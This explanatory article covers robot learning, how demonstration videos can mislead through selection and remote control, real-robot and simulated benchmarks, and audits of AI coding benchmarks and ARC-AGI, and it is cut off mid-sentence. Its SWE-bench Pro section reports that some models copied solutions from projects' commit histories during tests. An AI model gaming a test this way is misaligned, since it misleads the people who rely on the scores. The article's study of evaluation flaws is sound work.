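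The fourth problem is that objects slip. A person who feels an object sliding reflexively tightens their grip within about a tenth of a second. Many robots react more slowly. π0.7, a 2026 model from Hausman's company, Physical Intelligence, receives camera images and the positions of the robot's joints, but no readings from touch sensors. On most of the company's robots, it plans one second of movement at a time and follows the plan for 0.3 or 0.5 seconds before switching to a new one. A dropped can falls about 44 cm in 0.3 seconds. The robot may then have to find the can rolling on its side and plan a different grasp.

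Engineers can sometimes have a robot do a task in a way that avoids the hardest part. One event at the Games required robots to throw an arrow into a pot 1.5 metres away, and a slight change of grip altered the direction of the throw. Global Times' *Precision and power* (2026) reports that the winning team had its robot pick up the arrow with one hand and throw it with the other, so that the throwing hand always held the arrow at the same point. This method works well for one kind of arrow, but it works for few household objects.

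### Learning from human demonstrations

Because simulation is harder to use for handling objects, many companies train robots on examples of people doing the task. Typically, a person operates the robot by remote control while a computer records the camera images, the positions of the joints and the commands that move them. The company collects many recordings and labels each with an instruction, such as "clean up the kitchen".

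These recordings train a vision-language-action model, which turns images and a written instruction into robot movements. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe the process. Training starts from a model that already connects pictures with language, which gives the robot some idea of what a spoon looks like. The researchers then train it to predict the next short series of movements in each recording. In mathematical terms, they adjust the model to make this quantity as large as possible on average:

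log π(next movements | recent observations, instruction)

Here π is the probability the model assigns to the movements in the recording. The model scores well by imitating the demonstrator, so training alone doesn't require it to learn why a movement worked.

Imitation can go wrong when demonstrations differ. If half the demonstrators reach around a cup to the left and half to the right, a model that averages the two will reach straight into the cup. Modern models reduce this problem because they can represent several options at once, but Ai and colleagues found that recordings of mixed quality and style could still make a model worse.

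A model may also ignore its instructions. If the people in the recordings always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub, the model can predict what they will do from the picture of the table alone, so it may learn little from the words. It may then clear the table in the usual way even when someone asks for the opposite. A viewer who saw only the usual request could not tell that the model was ignoring the words.

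A third difficulty is that the robot's own mistakes cause a form of distribution shift. After a clumsy grasp, the robot may face a scene that no demonstrator produced, such as a can wedged against a plate. Its next movement is then more likely to be wrong, which takes it even further from the recorded demonstrations.

Companies can get around some of these problems by collecting many examples of a single task. To teach a robot to turn a sock inside out, Physical Intelligence used 176 successful demonstrations, or about eight hours of data, according to Understanding AI. At a pharmaceutical warehouse in China, a robot from Galbot took boxes off shelves and dropped them into a chute. Galbot had to retrain it for each new product, whereas a human worker who can pick up one box of medicine can normally pick up the next.

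### What π0.7 can do with unfamiliar tasks

Physical Intelligence designed π0.7 to need less of this task-by-task training. The company trained it on recordings from many kinds of robot, videos of people, material from the web and its earlier models' attempts, including failures. The researchers labelled recordings with their speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes, so that the model wouldn't simply copy the failures. When the robot works, its instructions specify high speed, a quality of 5 and no mistakes. A separate model can also supply pictures of what the scene should look like a few seconds later.

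Ai and colleagues tested whether π0.7 would follow instructions that went against its training data. In one task, the robot had to put rubbish in the tub and dishes in the bin. In another, it had to move food from the microwave to the fridge, although the recordings only showed food being moved from the fridge to the microwave. π0.7 did much better than the company's earlier models at both tasks, though it needed the generated pictures to succeed at the microwave task.

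The researchers also had the model fold shirts with a pair of large industrial arms, although all its shirt-folding data came from smaller robots. It succeeded in 80% of attempts, compared with 80.6% for ten experienced operators who controlled the same arms remotely and had never folded a shirt with them. This is strong evidence that a skill can carry over from one robot body to another. It doesn't show that the robot folds as well as a person does by hand, because the operators were working through an unfamiliar machine.

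The air-fryer test required several steps. The company had not collected any robot demonstrations of loading an air fryer, although similar appliances appeared in videos of people and in data from elsewhere. Ai and colleagues write that just asking the robot to cook a sweet potato "would not work", because the task is too long and complex. Instead, a person coached it with instructions such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer". π0.7 could follow this coaching far better than earlier models.

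The researchers then trained a second model on the coach's instructions so that it could give them automatically. With this model, the robot did about as well on its own as it had with live coaching. Its ability to grasp and open things had carried over to a new task, but the plan had come from a person. Someone who watched only the final version might think the robot had worked out how to use an air fryer.

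In the company's own tests, π0.7 often succeeded more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training data, and 60–80% of the time on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. Ai and colleagues say they can't be certain which tasks were truly new, because their data is so large that related movements may appear in it under other labels. They argue that recombining familiar movements is a useful form of generalization. That is reasonable, since people also use old skills to learn new appliances, but the possible overlap makes the results weaker evidence about tasks that need a movement the robot has never seen.

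### Whether more data will be enough

Physical Intelligence expects larger and more varied data to produce robots that people can simply instruct or coach. Two of its experiments are relevant to this prediction. In the first, the researchers trained laundry-folding models on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of their recordings, and on all of them. Models trained with labels for speed and quality kept improving as the data grew, even though the average quality of the data fell. Without the labels, more data sometimes made the models worse.

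In the second experiment, removing the 20% of data with the most varied tasks reduced success on new tasks much more than removing a random 20%. So the amount of data matters less than its variety and how well people label it. Neither experiment shows how far the improvement would continue. Developers of language models could start with a large share of all published text, as Newman points out, whereas robot companies have to make most of their recordings of physical work themselves.

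Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, doubts that imitation will be enough. He has argued for years that a machine needs a world model, which predicts the consequences of actions so the machine can compare plans before it moves. He expects such a model to learn mainly by watching how the world behaves, as infants do. The pictures that help π0.7 come from what its makers call a world model, so the two approaches overlap. But LeCun favours models that predict only the important features of a scene over ones that generate every detail of an image. π0.7's results don't show which approach will work better.

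Jonathan Hurst, who developed Cassie with Fern, would instead judge progress by whether humanoids can work autonomously for hours in warehouses and factories and create economic value, the Associated Press reports. His company, Agility Robotics, has spent much of the past two years making its humanoid safe in a warehouse. More demonstrations may teach a robot to move more boxes without giving its makers enough evidence that it won't injure someone.

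Working for hours also requires much higher reliability than a short test does. Suppose a chore consists of ten tasks, and the robot can't recover if one goes wrong. If it succeeds at each task 90% of the time, it will finish the whole chore about 35% of the time (0.9^10). At 70% per task, it will finish less than 3% of the time, and at 99%, about 90% of the time. A robot that can notice and correct its mistakes will do better.

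Theophile Gervet, president of the robotics company Genesis AI, told Understanding AI that robotics companies should focus on tasks that take five to ten minutes. He expects developers of general-purpose AI to solve the problem of planning longer tasks. Understanding AI doubts that planning can be separated so neatly from carrying out the shorter tasks, because people often change their plans because of what they learn while working. For example, a cook who finds that the potatoes have gone off has to choose another dish.

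### Moravec's paradox

Roboticists often explain the contrast between running and housework with Moravec's paradox, the idea that tasks that are hard for people are easy for machines, and vice versa. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement.

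Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made their brains extremely good at both. People see and move without conscious effort, so they don't notice how much work their brains are doing. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Moravec called it "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and believed it seems difficult only because people haven't had time to become good at it.

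The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan disputes both the pattern and the explanation in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. He says that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks, and that researchers pay attention mainly to the tasks that fit it:

| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | Playing noughts and crosses, judging how bright a picture is | Playing football |
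| Hard for people | Searching the web | Predicting share prices, reading undeciphered scripts |

Suppose tasks are sorted into four groups by whether they are easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines, with 100 tasks in each group. Knowing how hard a task is for people would then not help predict how hard it is for machines. But a researcher who ignored the tasks that are easy for both, because they are dull, and those that are hard for both, because no one is making progress on them, would find a perfect inverse relationship in the rest.

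Narayanan also doubts that reasoning is a separate, recent skill that machines can learn in isolation. The programs Moravec admired worked in narrow settings with fixed rules and failed on messier problems, where reasoning depends on common sense about the world. As a counterexample to the paradox, Narayanan cites computer vision, which people once used to illustrate it. Programs became much better at recognising objects around 2012, when researchers combined deep learning with graphics chips, but the main scientific ideas already existed when Moravec published his book. Narayanan warns that robotics could have a similar breakthrough, and that the paradox gives people false comfort about it.

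A weaker version of the paradox avoids some of these objections. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) states it as the claim that a task's difficulty for people is at best weakly related to its difficulty for AI. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but could not match people at outlining every cat in a photograph until the 2010s. This version doesn't predict which tasks will be hard for machines, but it is reason enough not to judge a robot by human standards.

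Running robots do not fit Moravec's original claim well, because he listed mobility among the skills that would be hard for machines. Animals moved around long before they had hands, so the evolutionary argument suggests that running is at least as hard to build as grasping. Yet robots learned to run well first. Robots practise running on a known floor but have to handle unknown objects, and this difference explains the order better than the age of the skills does.

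### What roboticists misjudge

Ding told Scientific American that people wrongly think it is harder for a robot to run a half marathon faster than a human than to fold laundry. Hausman, one of the researchers behind π0.7, admits that he can misjudge such things too. Hurst recalls that when Cassie ran five kilometres outdoors in 2021, perhaps six people in robotics were surprised to learn that reinforcement learning could control a real robot. Teams around the world now use that approach at a fraction of the cost.

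Specialists have also underestimated progress in handling objects. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published 15 tasks that he thought would push the limits of the field, including opening doors, making a peanut butter sandwich and peeling an orange. Three and a half months later, Physical Intelligence demonstrated a robot doing ten of them, which Holson called "wild". The robot took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all of them and failed nearly half the time. In January 2026 Holson published a harder list, which included hammering a nail and catching an egg without breaking it. More than seven months later, Understanding AI had found no announcement that anyone had solved any of its tasks.

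## Robot demonstration videos and controlled robot tests

A video of Physical Intelligence's robot succeeding at ten of Holson's tasks would be genuine, but viewers would need a count of every attempt to learn that nearly half failed.

### What viewers can't see in a film

A company can make a robot look more capable than it is without faking a single picture:

- A person outside the frame may be controlling the robot.
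- The company may have filmed many attempts and published the best one.
- Cuts may remove failures, pauses or moments when somebody stepped in, and the film may run faster than real time. A robot that needs two minutes to fold a shirt seems to need 15 seconds at eight times normal speed.
- Staff may have put each object exactly where the robot handles it best.
- The robot may have trained for weeks on this one task, with these objects in this room.

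Preparing a scene or rehearsing a task isn't dishonest in itself, but it can affect results even in a laboratory. In *RoboChallenge*, Yakefu, Xie and colleagues (2025) had three groups of people test the same robot models on two tasks. The first group had collected the training data and tried to reproduce its conditions, the second had only just read the instructions, and the third, the models' own developers, got the best results. The developers were learning from earlier runs where the robot tended to succeed and putting a box there, though they seemed to place it at random. Yakefu and colleagues call these places "sweet spots". A film crew that repeats a shot until it works could end up using them without intending to mislead anyone.

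### Tesla's Optimus event, October 2024

On 10 October 2024, Tesla presented its humanoid robot Optimus at "We, Robot", an event near Los Angeles. The robots danced, chatted with guests and made cocktails, according to ForkLog. Bloomberg reported the following week that Tesla employees had overseen many of these interactions remotely. Its unnamed sources said the robots had walked without outside control, according to Telecomlive's *Tesla's optimus bots remotely operated by humans at recent cybercab event*, which reprints part of the story.

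Robert Scoble, a guest, gave a similar account in a post about a robot serving drinks, quoted in Business Standard's *How Tesla's robots delivered drinks and smiles, but were 'not machines'*. He wrote that "a human is remote assisting". He added that an engineer had told him AI controlled the walking. One robot told people, "Today, I'm assisted by a human; I'm not yet fully autonomous", according to a later Fortune article on Optimus (2025). Guests could therefore find out about the human help by asking, but people watching the livestream couldn't. One viewer complained online that he had realised only when he saw the guests' videos.

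Tesla had not responded to the reports when Entrepreneur covered them in *‘Not Yet Fully Autonomous’*. Fortune says Tesla did not advertise its use of remote control. It also cites a Los Angeles Times report that Tesla may have used operators because Elon Musk, its chief executive, made a late request for the robots to take part. A year later, Musk wrote that Optimus's movements in a martial arts film were "AI, not tele-operated".

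That claim is compatible with the reports about the event, because martial arts, like walking, don't require a robot to handle objects. When Optimus walked over to a guest and poured a drink, its software may have controlled the walking while a person controlled much of the rest.

### 1X's NEO launch, October 2025

The robotics company 1X began taking orders for its household humanoid, NEO, on 28 October 2025. Customers could buy one for $20,000 or rent one for $499 a month. In the company's announcement, *NEO Home Robot*, Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) called NEO "the world's first consumer-ready humanoid robot" and said that it "automates everyday chores".

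Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tried 1X's humanoid robot NEO before its launch. It took two minutes to fold a shirt and nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher, she writes in a passage quoted in Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo, a Humanoid ‘Robot’ Housekeeper* (2025). A person wearing a virtual reality headset was controlling the robot. NEO did none of the tasks in her test autonomously, according to Fortune's launch report (2025).

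1X was open about using human operators. DroneXL (2025) calls its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, "refreshingly candid" in his conversation with Stern. In its FAQ, quoted by TBPN Digest (2025), 1X explained that NEO "works autonomously by default" and that owners could schedule a 1X employee to guide it through unfamiliar tasks. Jungco (2025) reports in *1X NEO Humanoid Robot Promises Help With Household Chores* that 1X says the robot will learn from every job it performs. Operators who do the chores therefore also produce the kind of demonstrations that companies use for training.

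A buyer would want to know what share of chores NEO could finish without an operator. Stern's test couldn't show this because an operator controlled everything. Even with a person making the decisions, folding one shirt took two minutes, so at least part of the difficulty lay in the robot's body or the remote control.

### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose a robot succeeds at a task with probability p, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that it succeeds at least once in n attempts is

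1 − (1 − p)^n

If a robot succeeds in 5% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. Its makers will therefore probably have a successful attempt to publish.

| Success rate | At least one success in 1 attempt | In 10 attempts | In 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | over 99.9% |
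| 90% | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A robot with a 5% success rate is almost as likely to succeed at least once in 50 attempts as one with a 90% success rate, so a film of one success is nearly useless for telling them apart. If the company instead announces a single attempt in advance and shows whatever happens, the better robot is 18 times as likely to succeed. A film of that success is good evidence, even though it could look identical to one picked from 50 attempts.

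Selection can also hide the mistakes that accumulate in a long task. A robot that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete 20 steps in a row only 36% of the time (0.95^20), but in ten attempts it has about a 99% chance of at least one flawless run. If the robot notices each failed step and can retry it once with the same chance of success, it completes each step 99.75% of the time and all 20 about 95% of the time.

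These figures assume that the steps don't affect each other, but they often do. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026) cites research in which completing one skill did not necessarily leave things in the state the next skill required. For example, a robot might put down a plate safely but too close to a wall to pick it up again.

Even when a company reports every attempt, a small number of attempts gives only a rough estimate of a robot's success rate. If a robot succeeds in nine of ten attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 98%. This range is a 95% confidence interval, which means that if the test were repeated many times, about 95% of the ranges calculated this way would contain the true rate. The interval narrows to 79% to 96% with 45 successes in 50 attempts, and to 83% to 94% with 90 in 100. A robot that fails all ten attempts could still have a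 true success rate of up to about 28%.

### How to compare robots fairly

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) describes a test that a team at Toyota Research Institute designed to limit these problems. The test compared two ways of teaching a robot a task: training a model on that task alone, or starting with a "large behavior model", which had already learned from about 1,700 hours of demonstrations covering hundreds of tasks, and training it further on the chosen task.

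For each starting scene, the tester ran every model in random order without knowing which one was running. Before each run, the tester laid a picture of the intended scene over the live camera image and moved the objects until the two matched. The team ran each model 50 times on each real task under each set of conditions, for a total of 1,800 runs with real robots. Fixing the number of runs in advance prevents testers from stopping after a lucky streak.

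The testers recorded each run by answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple. Other staff rechecked about 27% of the runs and disagreed about whether the robot had succeeded in 2.3% of them.

The broadly trained models did better overall, especially in changed conditions. One of them learned to set a breakfast table from 15% of the available demonstrations and outperformed a model trained only on the full set. The model without broad training never completed the task. Broad training did not help on every task. In a simulated task of turning a cup upside down, the broadly trained robot stayed in its starting position in 89 of 200 runs.

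The team chose tasks hard enough that the models would succeed around 50% of the time, because differences between models are easiest to see at that rate. The results are therefore better evidence of which training method works than of how often a robot would succeed in someone's kitchen.

To get more variety, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, had testers at seven universities invent their own tasks, using whatever objects and rooms they had. A central computer gave the testers two unnamed models to try one after the other in the same scene, and they recorded which did better. After each of the 612 comparisons, they also tried the other five models, which brought the total to 4,284 runs.

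The ranking based only on the pairs matched the ranking from all the runs more closely than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did. This suggests that variety can be more useful than strict standardisation for comparing general-purpose models. But a ranking doesn't show how often even the best robot succeeds, because when both robots fail, one can still win by failing less badly.

### Success rates on real robots

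RoboChallenge reports success rates as well as rankings. Its first benchmark has 30 tasks at a table, each simple enough for a person to do without practice. The organisers trained π0.5, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence, separately for each task, with up to 1,000 demonstrations. It then made ten attempts at each and succeeded in about 43% of them overall. The progress score in this table gives credit for completing part of a task and subtracts points for retries:

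| Task | Successes in 10 attempts | Progress score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Stack three bowls | 10 | 99.5 |
| Put a cup on a coaster | 9 | 96 |
| Open a drawer | 4 | 60.5 |
| Plug in a network cable | 2 | 65 |
| Put three books in their places on a shelf | 0 | 60 |
| Make a vegetarian sandwich | 0 | 29.5 |

The robot never finished shelving the books, but it usually got far enough that a video that ended slightly early could look like a success. Another version of π0.5, which learned many tasks together from about 50 demonstrations of each, succeeded only 18% of the time, though it beat the specialised version on a few tasks. Yakefu and colleagues thought the 18% success rate was impressive for so little data.

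RoboChallenge lets outside teams control its robots over the internet while running the models on their own computers. Yakefu and colleagues admit they can't check what a team is running, or whether a person is secretly helping. They ask teams to publish their models so others can repeat the results.

In *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five vision-language-action models on four kinds of robot to see how much the results depend on training for the exact task. In the first part, they trained each model on 100 demonstrations of each task, recorded at the test site with the same robot, then gave it 25 attempts at each of five tasks per robot.

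| Robot | Best model | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| SO-101, a cheap single arm | GR00T N1.7 | 82.4% |
| Franka, a research arm | π0.5 | 84.0% |
| YAM, a pair of arms | π0.5 | 93.6% |
| Unitree G1, a humanoid | none succeeded | 0% |

In the second part, the models got no training for the tasks they were tested on. Testers at 124 sites, including homes, offices, food courts and factories, made up tasks using what they had around them. They carried out 5,699 comparisons without knowing which models they were testing. No model succeeded more than 13% of the time in any of the six task categories, such as stacking things or handling cloth. Across all models, the success rate was 30.7% on the tasks that testers considered easiest and 0.4% on those they considered hardest.

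After training on the task, π0.5 used the pair of arms to sweep up with a dustpan and brush in all 25 attempts. A film of any of those attempts would fairly show how well it did that job, but would be a very poor guide to what the model could do with a job that a stranger had just thought of. The two parts of the test also used different tasks, so the lack of specific training may not account for the whole difference in results.

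Results varied greatly even among tasks the models had been trained on. With the Franka arm, the model LingBot-VLA v2 opened a drawer in every attempt but never put a marker pen in a holder. Another model, MolmoAct2, never opened the drawer but put the pen in the holder in 88% of attempts.

The G1 is made by Unitree, which also made the backflipping gala robots. None of the models ever completed any of the G1's five tasks, though they made partial progress. The failures can't all be due to the robot's body, because people completed the same tasks by remote control when they recorded the demonstrations.

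The second part also included three general-purpose language models that controlled the robots through software. Nguyen and colleagues compared them with the vision-language-action models in 901 pairs of attempts. The language models made more progress in 394 pairs, less in 265 and the same amount in 242. On average, Grok 4.7 did worse than the vision-language-action models it was compared with, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did better. Someone who assumed that a language model couldn't control a robot arm would have underestimated those two, although they too usually failed to finish the task.

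### Changed scenes and simulated chores

Real-robot tests are slow, so researchers also use simulations, where they can change one thing and leave everything else the same. LIBERO is a popular benchmark of simulated tabletop tasks on which many models succeed more than 90% of the time. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, altered the scenes in seven ways. These are success rates for three of the models, in per cent:

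| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Camera moved | 59.7 | 15.8 | 4.3 |
| Robot arm starts in another position | 37.2 | 6.6 | 50.3 |
| Different background | 92.4 | 78.5 | 80.0 |
| Instruction reworded | 81.5 | 61.0 | 71.8 |

The models performed fairly well with reworded instructions, partly because instructions had little effect on what some of them did. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with no instruction. When the researchers changed the requested item from alphabet soup to tomato sauce, models still tended to pick up the soup.

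*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) concludes from similar tests that scores above 90% largely reflect memorization. Newer models are much less fragile. π0.5 succeeded in 84.6% of the altered LIBERO-Plus tasks, according to *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). The model in *ΔWAM* (2026) succeeded 98.2% of the time in the original scenes and 96.2% when the arm started in a different position, but it had more trouble with moved cameras and large rearrangements of the scene. Developers now know which seven changes to prepare for, so strong results on this benchmark don't show how a model would handle an unlisted change.

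BEHAVIOR is a benchmark that tests simulated robots on longer household chores that require moving around a home and using both arms. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak, 2025) describes the winner of the 2025 competition, which scored 26% across 50 chores. The score includes credit for partly finished chores, so the share of chores completed may be lower.

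The runner-up, described in *Openpi Comet* (2025), scored 34.5% on the validation tests, which developers can use while improving a model, but only 25.1% on the private test. Scores often drop this way when developers have tuned a system to the tests they can see, though the private test may also have been harder.

By October 2026, the benchmark had 100 chores. Hammele, Huber and colleagues (2026) report in *What Actually Matters?* that a model based on the 2025 winner scored 39% on the benchmark's public test. Because the set of chores changed, it is hard to say how much of the increase is real improvement. Hammele and colleagues also found that techniques that had helped in smaller tests did not help equally across all 100 chores.

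### Robots at work

The owner of a warehouse or factory can make a robot's job easier than housework. The robot usually stays in one place and handles known objects, and its makers can record demonstrations at the same workstation. These conditions resemble the first part of RoboColosseum more than the second, so a robot could do well in a factory and still be of little use in an unfamiliar home.

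Figure, another maker of humanoids, had a robot working at a BMW factory in South Carolina by late 2024. Xataka On described the robot's speed and movements at the time as very limited compared with a person's. Agibot's robots completed 1,730 tasks in the Shanghai shop, an average of one per robot every five minutes.

Totals like this are hard to interpret without a record of how often people stepped in. Suppose two robots each try to move a box every 30 seconds and need help whenever they fail. A robot with a 95% success rate would need help every ten minutes on average. One with a 99% success rate would need it every 50 minutes, so one person could look after several. Both would look impressive in a one-minute film, because even the less reliable robot would move two boxes without a mistake about 90% of the time.

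A company should say whether it counts a run as a success when a person helped the robot. In RoboColosseum, testers could stop a run that threatened to damage something, and stopped runs counted as failures. The testers stopped testing one model on a drawer after one attempt and another on a microwave door after nine, and both models scored zero for the remaining attempts.

### What demonstrations are good for

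One genuine success proves that a task is possible. The demonstrations of Holson's tasks were strong evidence that robotics was advancing faster than he had expected, despite the high failure rate. The first success may matter more than the average success rate to an engineer deciding whether a method is worth developing.

Even a remote-controlled demonstration can be informative if its makers disclose that a person is controlling the robot. It shows that the robot's body can do the task when a person makes the decisions. If a skilled operator can't get a robot to fold a shirt quickly, engineers have reason to check its hands and controls before blaming its software.

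Public competitions make it harder to publish only the best attempt, because the organisers choose the task and the date, and spectators see the failures. At the Robot Games in Beijing, for example, reporters could count the teams that failed to finish the firefighting contest. Companies can still choose which contests to enter, and a clip of the winner will probably reach more people than the full results.

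### Questions to ask about a robot video

The most useful thing to find out is usually how many attempts the company made, because one success in one attempt means far more than one in 50. Other questions can help a viewer judge how much else the robot could do:

- Did a person control any of the movements, and does the company say so clearly?
- Is the film a single take at normal speed, and does it continue until the task is finished?
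- Who arranged the objects, and had the robot trained with them or in that room?
- Would the robot still succeed if someone moved the camera, replaced an object or asked for something else?
- How often did people step in, and did the company count those runs as successes?
- Has anyone outside the company repeated the task, and did they decide beforehand how many attempts to make?

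## How general ability is measured in AI software

Software benchmarks avoid some of the problems with robot videos. Every model attempts the same tasks, a program usually marks the answers, and the score reflects failures as well as successes. A high score can still be weak evidence of general ability.

A test score can misrepresent a model's general ability because of contamination, which occurs when the model's training material includes the test questions or their answers. The model may then reproduce a solution from its training material instead of working it out. Faulty marking can also distort the score by rejecting right answers or accepting wrong ones. The tasks may also be too narrow. For example, a test made up of bug fixes from a dozen projects covers little of what programmers do.

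All of these weaken a test's construct validity, which is how well it measures the ability its users say it measures. A test can lack construct validity even if its questions are secret and its marking is perfect. A written driving exam, for example, can show whether someone knows the rules of the road but not whether they can park.

### The SWE-bench audits

SWE-bench Verified, for years the usual test of how well models write software, has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem is a bug report or feature request that a programmer had already resolved by changing the code. The model gets the report or request and the old code, and writes its own change. That change must pass all of the hidden tests, which check that the problem is solved and that the rest of the program still works.

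OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 from an older benchmark. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500 that seemed sound. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review by OpenAI. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. It picked the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers examined each one.

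They found serious faults in 82 of these problems (59.4%). In 49 cases, the tests required a detail that the description didn't mention. One problem was to make a diagram tool read a certain kind of label in Python code. The tests required a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so a change that worked would fail unless its author happened to choose the same name. In another 26 cases, the tests checked for things nobody had asked for. One of these problems came from a change that fixed three bugs, and the tests covered all three even though the description covered only one.

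The 59.4% applies only to problems that models often failed. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark. If all of them were unsolvable, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and models scoring 80.9% would have almost reached it.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a setting that the problem description did not specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced that setting, which suggests it had seen the later code or its release notes.

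To look for more contamination, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three models about each problem for up to 15 turns, and found clear cases in all three. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for one problem from a short piece of its description. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a problem and its solution from only the problem's identification number. Because GPT-5 had the answers, OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5's prompts hadn't revealed too much. The examples show that the models were trained on some of the problems, but not how much this raised their scores.

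A score of 80% doesn't show whether a model lost more points to overly strict tests than it gained from remembering solutions. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended a harder one, SWE-bench Pro.

OpenAI withdrew that recommendation a few months later, after another audit. The best models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents reviewed these tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and 200 were classed as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Human engineers, five to a task, put the number at 249, or 34.1%. They found overly strict tests, incomplete or misleading descriptions, and tests so weak that an unfinished fix could pass. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the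 filter had let through, so the true number may be higher.

Models can pass some broken tasks. By the lower count, 531 tasks are sound. A model with a pass rate of 80.3% passes about 587, so at least 56 of those must be broken. Weak tests probably explain some of these passes, and models may also have found the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes. A programmer may reasonably consult these records at work, but doing so during the test defeats its purpose.

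In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a member of the forum LessWrong who checked the full set found that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable, and wrote that the benchmark tested a model's ability to "read maintainers' minds". The 15–24% estimate is lower than OpenAI's, perhaps because it leaves out tasks that are too easy to pass.

Even with better tests, a change could pass all of them and still give the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, good reason to reject it. The code might be hard to read, break the project's conventions or be difficult to change later.

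### Measuring how efficiently a system learns

The AI researcher François Chollet proposed in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that general intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills. He argued that skill at a known task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce that skill with enough training or by building in their own knowledge. Dellacherie's Tetris program plays well but never learns, so it has no intelligence by this definition. If two systems reach the same level at an unfamiliar game, the one that needed less practice and less built-in knowledge is more intelligent.

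Someone who only wants a clean spreadsheet may not care how the system learned to make one, and may do better with a system that has practised the task a million times. Chollet's measure is more useful for predicting how a system will handle a task that nobody prepared it for.

To test his idea, Chollet designed a set of puzzles, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation runs the ARC-AGI series and reviews its history in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). People needed about 30 seconds per puzzle. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, got about 20% right by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did badly until late 2024, when reasoning models made rapid progress. The foundation published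 ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, with puzzles that take people about five minutes each.

The foundation kept its test puzzles secret but believes contamination affected the results anyway. Models receive the puzzles as grids of numbers. While solving one, Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote about "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which are the colours ARC puzzles use for those numbers. The prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colour code, so the model had almost certainly seen ARC material in training.

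Seeing old puzzles doesn't reveal the answers to new ones. But a developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically, train on the successful reasoning and repeat this millions of times. The test puzzles would then be familiar even if they stayed secret. The foundation thinks this has happened, intentionally or not. The colours are good evidence that ARC puzzles were in the training data, but much weaker evidence of practice on that scale.

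### Unfamiliar games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, uses games instead of puzzles. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nothing moves between turns, so speed doesn't matter. Nobody tells the player the rules or how to win, so it has to try actions, work out what they do, infer the probable goal and plan how to reach it.

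The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols such as keys, and tried to avoid resemblance to existing video games. Any two games had to differ enough that one short program couldn't solve both. Random play had to solve a level less than once in 10,000 attempts, with some exceptions for the easy first levels. There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models and 55 more for a competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and work differently, so practising on the public set should help less.

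The score depends on how many actions the player takes. For each level, the foundation compares an AI's count with the median count of the people who completed it:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

Suppose the human baseline is 10 actions. An AI that also takes 10 scores 100%. With 20 actions it scores 25%, and with 40 it scores 6.25%. The ratio is squared to penalise a system that tries everything until something works. In the paper's example, an AI takes 100 actions and scores 1%. In an official run, however, testers stop the AI at five times the human count, so that attempt would end after 50 actions and score zero.

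Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5. If the AI finishes the first three levels with 10, 20 and 40 actions, against a human figure of 10 each time, its score for the game is

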